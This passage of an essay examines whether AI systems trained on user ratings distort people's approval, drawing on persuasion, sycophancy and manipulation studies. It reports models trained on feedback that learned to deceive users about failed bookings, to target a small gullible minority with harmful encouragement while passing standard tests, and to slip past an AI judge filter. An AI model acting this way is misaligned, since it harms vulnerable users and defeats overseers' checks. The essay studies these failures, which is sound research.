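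Telling people how the influence worked, as Christman's test requires, doesn't solve the problem if the influence has also made them stop minding it. Nor does giving them more information if the learner chooses that information. Another of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor stresses how much he has to lose without it, and he has it. In a parallel world, his doctor stresses how much he has to lose by having it, and he refuses. The doctor need not say anything false in either case. An assistant seeking the listener's informed approval could likewise present the quartet's promising opening first and its aimless ending only after she had made up her mind.

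The unanimity test, which requires all of a person's selves to approve, resists the AI system's influence better than the other tests in this section because a later self's approval cannot override an earlier self's disapproval. But it may also rule out almost everything.

### Checks that the learner doesn't control

A developer could ask people whom the system hasn't influenced. For cases like Mary's, Sunstein suggests finding out what informed people usually choose when they have to choose actively, with no default. For the quartet, that might mean asking people who know chamber music well but have never used the assistant, so it can't have produced their approval. They need to know the music because two stars from people who can't follow the cello would be little evidence of whether the explanation revealed any merit. But their tastes may differ from the listener's, and the baseline problem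 returns if nearly everyone uses an assistant.

Someone other than the assistant could also choose some of the information. For example, a critic who dislikes the quartet could pick half of what the listener hears about it before she gives her considered rating. The critic would influence her too, but the assistant could no longer raise its score by leaving out the ending. RLHS does something like this by having a simulation report the outcome instead of the chatbot. The protection would be weaker if developers trained the person or system choosing the information to raise the same ratings.

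A third check is whether people reach the same judgment by different routes of reflection. Developers could randomly vary the order in which listeners hear the case for the quartet and the case against it. If 80% endorse their approval after hearing the praise first, and 76% after hearing the criticism first, the order makes little difference. If the second figure were 30%, much of the endorsement in the first group would be due to the order. Yudkowsky's requirement that people's extrapolated wishes agree is similar. Agreement counts for less if the routes share a bias, as they would if every listener had learned about music from the same assistant.

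Disagreement between routes doesn't prove manipulation, because there may be no single right answer. Mary might do equally well on either insurance plan. Even then, Sunstein points out, the standard excludes some options. In his example, Gretchen's employer rearranges the cafeteria so that she sees the salads first, and she comes to like them. If she had disliked them, the nudge would have failed by her own judgement. A learner could likewise drop whatever people reject by every route and let them choose among the rest. If it has to set a default, as Mary's insurer does, Sunstein thinks somebody must ask directly which default makes people better off. For Mary, that could mean checking whether each plan pays for the care she turns out to need.

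## Does influence on approval follow merit, and do people notice it?

Several of the learning rules depend on facts about people. Discounting persuaded approval requires knowing whether the learner's persuasion works better for good things than for bad ones, and asking people to endorse the learner's influence relies on their noticing it. Researchers have tested both, though mostly with paintings, political opinions and factual questions rather than with anything like a listener's slowly growing love of a quartet.

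### Practice and repeated exposure

David Hume argued in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that people become better judges of an art through practice and by comparing works. If so, a playlist of quartets could make the listener's approval better evidence of merit. But psychologists have found that people tend to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they have learned nothing about it. In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, the philosopher Nanay notes that this "mere exposure effect" occurs even with images shown too briefly to be seen consciously.

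In 2003, the psychologist James Cutting tested whether people prefer Impressionist paintings they are more likely to have seen before. He matched 66 paintings with others by the same artist, of similar date and subject, and counted how often each appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. Adults tended to prefer the painting in each pair that appeared more often, but children did not.

This might only mean that publishers choose better paintings and that adults can recognise them. To test this, Cutting showed 51 of the pairs to a class of students over 21 lectures, for about two seconds at a time and without comment. The less-published painting of each pair appeared four times and the more-published one once. Afterwards, 116 students chose the more-published painting 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides. About eight seconds of viewing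 had removed the more-published painting's advantage, though other differences between the classes may also have contributed.

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tried the same thing with paintings they considered bad, by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics regard as kitsch. For comparison, they used works by John Everett Millais, a respected English Pre-Raphaelite. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, more than 100 students took part. During classes, one group saw some paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Exposure made students like Kinkade's paintings less. It didn't have this effect on Millais's, which the university reports they came to like more.

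Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on the value of what people are exposed to. This would support Hume and the view that whether approval is fitting depends only on its object, because approval that survived three months of the playlist would be better evidence of value than a first reaction.

Comparing one good painter with one bad one can't establish that much, because Kinkade's paintings differ from Millais's in many ways and might simply be the kind that people tire of sooner. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* points out that more participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade, so reputation may have affected the results.

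It is also hard to choose bad paintings without assuming the answer. In *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe looking for paintings for a follow-up experiment. They considered some crude-looking ones by Armen Eloyan but dropped them after starting to like them, reasoning that bad paintings should have become less appealing. An experiment that selects its bad paintings this way can't test whether exposure makes people like bad paintings less. The original result doesn't have this flaw, at least on this account, but any attempt to extend it will need another way to identify bad art.

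The two sets of results are compatible. Cutting compared paintings that were probably close in quality, while Meskin and colleagues compared painters whom critics place far apart. In reply, Cutting accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art, but maintained that people prefer what they have seen more often when other things are equal. Exposure might therefore put people off kitsch and still determine which of two respectable quartets they prefer. That would be a serious problem for a recommender, since much of what it ranks is similar in quality.

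Nanay also objects that participants usually said how much they liked a painting within a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent an average of two hours in front of a painting before judging it. A quick reaction is probably related to a considered judgement, but it isn't the same thing. Nanay's other objection is that the experiments tested people only on the paintings they had seen, so the results don't show whether seeing one Sisley changes what people think of other Sisleys, let alone of Impressionism. A listener who had acquired better taste should be able to apply it to quartets she has never heard.

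### A number on the screen

Displayed ratings provide a simpler test of whether influence follows merit. In the song-pricing experiments, even randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for songs. A random rating contains no information about a song's merit, so any approval it adds can't follow merit. This is a reason for a learner to discount such approval or ignore it.

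Viewers' ratings of television programmes also moved towards the displayed number. An invented example shows how such an error might develop in a recommender's data. Suppose every listener would give the quartet two stars without a prediction, but moves halfway towards any prediction she sees. If the system predicts five stars, the first listener gives 3.5. If it then predicts 3.5, the next gives 2.75, and the error keeps halving as each rating becomes the next prediction. A system that kept displaying five stars would keep receiving 3.5, and might overestimate the quartet's quality as a result.

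The calculation assumes that seeing a predicted rating affects only the ratings users give, not their enjoyment. Developers could test this by hiding predictions from a random group of users who had seen them earlier and asking for new ratings. On the view that new approval creates new value, a lasting rise in enjoyment would matter, but a temporary change in ratings would not.

### What makes AI persuasive

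In a conversation, an AI gives people reasons as well as a verdict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines how such conversations affected 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their later answers with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

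The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. The researchers told them to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or moral appeals. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to each person added less than half a point on average.

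Facts ought to change people's minds, but the more persuasive models and methods tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. They then had chatbots generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to shift opinion most. In open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method resembles training on induced approval because it rewards a reply for the agreement it produces, whether or not the opinion deserves agreement.

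The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The loss of accuracy could therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. Even so, rewarding a learner for persuasion would not discourage inaccuracy.

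The experiments used political opinions from both left and right, so they can't show whether better policies are easier to argue for. Testing that requires claims whose truth researchers can check.

### Persuading people of true and false claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to a chatbot randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking system classified 91% of the theories as false. If persuasion followed truth, arguing against the theories should have worked much better than arguing for them.

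The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief toward the position the chatbot argued for, on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

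Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbots promoted the theories about as well as they refuted them. Truth had some advantage in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

The accuracy instruction reduced the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two thirds and had little effect on debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than without the accuracy instruction. But it still persuaded people to some extent by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Requiring every claim to be true therefore doesn't guarantee that influence will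 follow merit.

A fourth experiment tested four leading models of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 substantially raised and lowered people's belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and people's belief fell by an average of 14 points even when the researchers told the model to raise it. In these experiments, whether influence followed the truth depended much more on the system than on people's ability to resist falsehood. This supports the view that approval counts only if it was formed in the right way, since we would learn more from a record of how the system argued than from the person's final opinion.

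The false beliefs were also easy to correct. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. This supports checking a person's approval against what they would think if they were better informed, provided that somebody supplies the correction.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations about two recent events, the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with conversations on an irrelevant subject. They also lowered it more than a written list of information did, by 5.6 points in one experiment and 6.5 in the other, which implies that the list alone lowered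 belief by only about a point. A conversation can address a person's particular doubts, which would be a good reason for it to work better, but it can also create rapport or make disagreement awkward. The comparisons don't separate these explanations.

### Learning whom to trust

People who use the same assistant for months might learn from experience how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and had them discuss five of these with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

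The researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows how often the chatbot convinced students in the fifth conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the right answers | Students didn't learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

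Without feedback, students placed as much trust in a chatbot that had misled them four times as in one that had been right four times. Even with feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong convinced most of them.

A third experiment made persuasion harder by using a question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it convinced 67% of students if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

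These experiments provide real figures for the calculation that discounts persuaded approval, with true and false answers in place of good and bad music. In the final conversations of the first experiment, the chatbot convinced 76% of students when its answer was true and 82% when it was false. If true and false answers were equally likely beforehand, a student's agreement would leave the probability that the answer was true at about 48%, so it would be no evidence of truth. Across two experiments, in the first conversations, which concerned questions students felt sure about, the chatbot convinced 84% when its answer was true and 57% when it was false. Agreement would then raise the probability from 50% to 60%.

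Jones and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of an answer often lack the knowledge to detect a falsehood. A listener new to chamber music may be in the same position, while a cellist might notice that an explanation doesn't match the score. If so, a learner should give approval won by persuasion more weight when it comes from someone who could have caught the mistake. When nobody could have caught it, the approval should get almost no weight, so a learner that judges only by the object will behave much like one that disregards influenced approval.

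It is also harder to give people feedback on their taste than on their physics answers, because no one can show the listener the right answer after she rates the quartet five stars.

People may be less wary of machines than of one another. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that students followed chatbots' advice 83% of the time and other people's 65%. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than experts, even though the researchers let the most persuasive people prepare in advance and offered them large cash rewards. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the assistant's remark about clever people is a realistic example.

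### Belief, liking and action

Most of the persuasion experiments measured beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about taste. Approval differs from belief because the listener could believe the quartet is excellent without enjoying it, or love it without having any opinion of its quality. An assistant that convinced her of the composer's importance might change only what she believes. Political opinions fall between the two, since agreeing with a policy partly means favouring it.

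These experiments do contain some direct evidence about approval of the chatbots themselves. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who heard the case for a theory gave the chatbot's arguments an average of 4.11 out of 5, while those who heard the case against gave 3.84. The first group also rated their chatbot as more informative and cooperative, and their trust in AI increased more. Both groups considered their chatbots about equally unbiased. Training on these ratings would favour the chatbot that had misled people. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so only the debunking chatbot had to contradict them.

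People's behaviour may change for different reasons than their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and types of conversation, and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, conditions in which people said they had learned more produced larger changes in attitude (a correlation of 0.85), but not in behaviour such as signing a petition. A music service that learns from both ratings and plays would therefore need to estimate its influence on each separately. An explanation that improves the listener's opinion of the quartet might have little effect on how often she plays it.

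People may also apply higher standards to what they say in public. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. After the debunking conversations, the proportion willing to post in favour of their theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. No model that promoted the theories raised the proportion willing to post in favour by more than 9 points. Debunking therefore changed what people would share more than promotion did, even though the two changed private belief by about the same amount. A public recommendation might likewise be better evidence of a quartet's merit than a private rating, if people are more careful when their reputation is at stake, but they might also recommend difficult music to look clever.

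When approval is measured also matters, especially if new approval creates value only once it has settled. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. A learner that recorded opinions straight after the conversation would have treated the change as settled, even though more than half of it had disappeared a month later.

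### Whether people notice

Jones and colleagues asked students afterwards to rate how often the chatbot had been wrong, from 1 to 7. Students who had learned the right answers from feedback gave the chatbot that was always wrong 5.6 and the one that was always right 3.0. Without feedback, the ratings were 4.0 and 3.0, so these students had noticed something, yet the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them just as often. Even students who had received feedback couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

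People can also fail to notice when someone misreports their own choices to them, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of task that supplies training data for chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. After some pairs, a second page showed the chosen reply and asked the worker to justify the choice. Four times per worker, this page instead showed the rejected reply and labeled it as the worker's choice.

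The workers objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker had chosen an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page instead showed a reply that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The workers' written reasons suggest they hadn't all forgotten their choices. In 34.5% of cases, the reasons fitted the reply they had originally chosen. In 21%, they fitted the substitute, and in most of the rest they were too vague to fit either. Some people may have noticed something was wrong and said nothing, because nine workers who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

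This experiment shows that people can be unreliable when they explain their preferences, but it doesn't show that their preferences changed. In ordinary training, developers would have recorded the original choice before any swap. Wu cites earlier studies in which such swaps affected people's voting intentions and which faces they later chose. If the same happens with AI replies, a misleading summary of what a user likes could shift the user's preferences toward what it describes.

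Wu's second experiment tested whether language models could replace human judges. Fifteen models each chose between two replies, and Wu then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the models could still read their earlier answers, and when those answers contained only the choice, without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. AI judges like these would not have been a dependable check on approval that someone was trying to change.

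The third experiment measured how unreliable choices affect a reward model. Wu reversed a share of the choices in a large set of human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of the choices were reversed for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. The share of pairs ranked correctly, which is the usual test of a reward model, fell by less than one percentage point when Wu reversed 10% of the choices. Reversing the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing the easy ones.

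Wu reversed choices on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how many choices are unreliable in practice. An assistant's influence would also probably push choices in one direction, unlike random reversals. But developers who relied on the usual test might not notice either kind of error, and a listener's preferences are probably easiest to influence when the comparison is close.

Some people detect manipulation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions from a large online forum about ChatGPT. Users described recognising flattery from stock phrases, comparing several chatbots, and checking whether an answer changed with the wording of the question. One person proposed deliberately bad business ideas to a chatbot, a sensible test of whether its approval depended on merit, and found that it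 supported them all. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many others miss it.

These results are a problem for any rule that relies on asking people whether an assistant influenced them. They don't rule out the view that approval must have the right history, because Christman's test concerns what a person would think if she attended to how her attitude developed. But someone else will often have to discover the influence and tell her. The view that a learner should disregard approval it could have influenced is less affected, because applying it requires records of what the learner did and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the influence.

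### Telling education from mere liking

An experiment could test whether an assistant educates people or only makes them like more things. Researchers would randomly assign people new to chamber music to one of four groups for three months. The first group would hear explanations of the pieces on a playlist, the second would get the playlist without comment, the third would hear the same flattering remark about every piece, and the fourth would have no assistant.

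The researchers would need both good and poor quartets in the same style. They would have to choose the quartets before measuring anyone's reaction, to avoid the difficulty with Eloyan's paintings. Musicians who had never used the assistant could choose them, although earlier influences will have shaped their tastes too. The researchers could also include versions of the good quartets with wrong notes or sections in the wrong order, which are worse by almost anyone's standard.

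Each listener would hear half of the pieces during the three months. At the end, she would listen to all of them in full and rate them without seeing any predictions. The table shows how her ratings should differ from those of the group without an assistant.

| What the assistant did | Good pieces she knew | Poor pieces she knew | New good pieces | New poor pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught her to hear merit | Higher | Lower or unchanged | Higher | Lower or unchanged |
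| Made familiar pieces more pleasant | Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gave her a liking for the style | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Made her tire of poor pieces | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The new pieces are essential because, on familiar pieces alone, learning to hear merit could look much like tiring of poor music, which could also explain the Kinkade result. Nanay recommends testing whether the effects of exposure extend to unfamiliar works, but that is not enough, because a general liking for the style would raise the ratings of new pieces too. The best measure of education is how much more the ratings of new good pieces rise than those of new poor ones. If explanations raised the ratings of the good pieces by 0.8 stars and the poor ones by 0.7, they would mostly have produced a general liking for the style.

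The same experiment could test whether listeners notice the influence. Before learning the purpose of the study, they would say how much their taste had changed and what they thought had changed it. Researchers could compare these answers with each listener's initial ratings and group. They could then tell the listeners what the assistant had done and ask them to rate the pieces again, and once more a year later.

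People would still interpret some results differently. Suppose the playlist gave listeners a lasting love of every quartet in the style, good or poor, and they were still glad of it after learning how they got it. Someone who thinks whether approval fits depends only on the object would say the listeners now overrate the poor quartets, while someone who thinks new approval creates new value would say they have more music to enjoy.

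## What happens when AI systems are trained on approval

An assistant that learns from a listener's ratings can raise them by playing songs she already likes. It can also hide a fact that would have lowered her rating, for example that it failed to buy the concert tickets she asked for. Or it can change what she approves of, as the playlist did with the quartet.

The ratings may look the same in all three cases, but the approval behind them differs. If the assistant only matched her taste, it didn't create that taste. If it hid a fact, she will probably withdraw her approval when she finds out, but if it changed her standards, she may see no reason to.

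### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win thumbs-up ratings in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the replies with high ratings and away from those with low ones.

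| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do | How this won approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish | Matched what the user wanted |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views | Matched what the user believed |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | Claim the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | Hid a fact |
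| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers so that more users took the risk | Hid facts and changed a decision |

The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Several Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

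Only the advice setting involved anything like changing the person, and the change was to one decision in a very short conversation. None of the simulated users had tastes that could develop over months. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that training on approval rewards gaming it, but it doesn't settle whether longer horizons make the problem worse, as the theory of influence incentives predicts.

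One objection is that the model learned to behave badly because the researchers designed users who rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that their advice setting is unrealistic, and that many real people in a therapy-style conversation would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. They reply that only a few users need to be like the simulated ones for a model to learn this behaviour.

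### Targeting a small minority

To test this reply, they made only some users in the therapy setting susceptible. Each conversation began with background on the user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

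If the model had to treat all users alike, it would earn the most reward by giving good advice, because 98% of users rewarded good advice. But it could tell the two groups apart, so it could give each group the kind of response that group rewarded.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with that share of susceptible users.

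This is also a problem for a learner that discounts approval according to how well its own influence tracks merit. An average over all users could look reassuring even if approval from the susceptible 2% was worthless as evidence, so the learner would need a separate estimate for each kind of person it can recognise.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to susceptible users, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The written reasoning may not reflect what caused the replies, but the result is still a reason for caution about tests that rely on a system to judge whether its own influence is acceptable, such as the disclosure test in Claude's constitution.

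Real users may not reveal their weaknesses so clearly or reward flattery so consistently. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which used human raters and found that training on feedback can teach models to mislead people about factual questions and code. This is evidence that models learn to hide facts from real people, but not that they learn to change people's values.

### Safety training and filtering

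Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

The other was to have a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving this model a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

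In the booking setting, filtering backfired. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to steer users away from booking at all. This is harder to detect, because travellers discover a false claim when they have no ticket, but may never learn that there was an error if they were talked out of the trip.

The judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, it detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the manipulation was subtler, so the judge often missed it.

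Filtering discards approval that a judge thinks the system won improperly, so it applies the view that approval counts only if it was formed in the right way. It shares that view's weakness, because the system was still rewarded for any manipulation the judge missed. Under both remedies, the system's reward was still the user's rating.

Hindsight ratings like those Liang and colleagues collected would penalise false claims about bookings, but not harmful encouragement that a user remains glad to have received.

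### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in 2025. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

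The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

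This is evidence from a real product that approval can favour a worse system. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Like the hearts for Meta's cheerful chatbot, it doesn't show that anybody's values changed.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help if people come to regret being flattered, but like any longer horizon, it could also strengthen the model's incentive to change people.

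### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

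The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a critical chatbot.

| Effect of affirming advice, compared with critical advice | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflicts |
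|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received affirming advice. Yet people rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return for similar advice. They often called the affirming models objective or fair.

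The approval in these experiments concerned the participant's own conduct. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is an independent, though fallible, standard for whether that conduct deserved approval. Affirming advice moved people away from the forum's verdict, and a system trained on their ratings would have been rewarded for giving that advice.

Part of the effect may have come from what the advice left out, since the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If so, some participants might have changed their minds on hearing the other side, and the effect would be due more to hidden facts than to changed values. The researchers measured people's views only once, right after they received the advice.

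It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to flattery, because flattery was compared with criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may have arisen at least as much because criticism made people reconsider as because flattery made them stubborn.

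Some simple remedies had little effect. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. Making the replies less warm and human didn't reduce their influence either.

Letting people choose their chatbot may not prevent sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

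Wanting affirmation can be reasonable. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought it from ChatGPT. Their approval may be fitting if they value the chatbot as a comfort, even if the same replies would deserve a low rating as advice. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether they were rating the reply as comfort or as advice.

### How people rate conversations with Claude

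In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to find real conversations with Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that secret agents are following them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message a user sends in a courtship.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

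| What the classifiers found in a rated conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user's value judgements had been distorted | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

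People who had adopted false beliefs understandably gave high ratings, since they didn't know the beliefs were false. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. By contrast, people who had sent messages Claude drafted sometimes regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The classifiers often identified distorted values and actions by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to give it a thumbs-down. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people notice when an AI distorts their values. The method would miss someone whose values had changed so thoroughly that she was glad of it. In the larger sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers detected no distorted value judgements. They warn that people may not recognise such a distortion for years, or may never return to the conversation to mention it.

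The link between high ratings and potentially harmful conversations is a correlation. People choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The pattern appeared across subject areas, so it can't be explained only by people rating relationship advice more generously than help with code. But among people who want relationship advice, those who ask for reassurance may give more generous ratings than those who ask for criticism.

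The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. Repeated training on approval could explain this, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or how much people confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

They also compared different replies to the same prompt. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model (another name for a reward model) to select the highest-scoring reply from groups of increasing size. Choosing from a larger group imitates training harder on the preference model's scores. If the preference model had given harmful replies higher scores, their share among the selected replies should have risen with group size, but it hardly changed.

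The preference model therefore didn't prefer harmful replies as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them either. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on thumbs-up ratings alone. The prompts were also artificial, and the AI grader was inconsistent.

### Following people for several weeks

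To find out whether AI systems change what people approve of, researchers need to follow the same people over time. Recent studies have begun to do this, mostly by asking how people feel about AI and about one another.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. This difference appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

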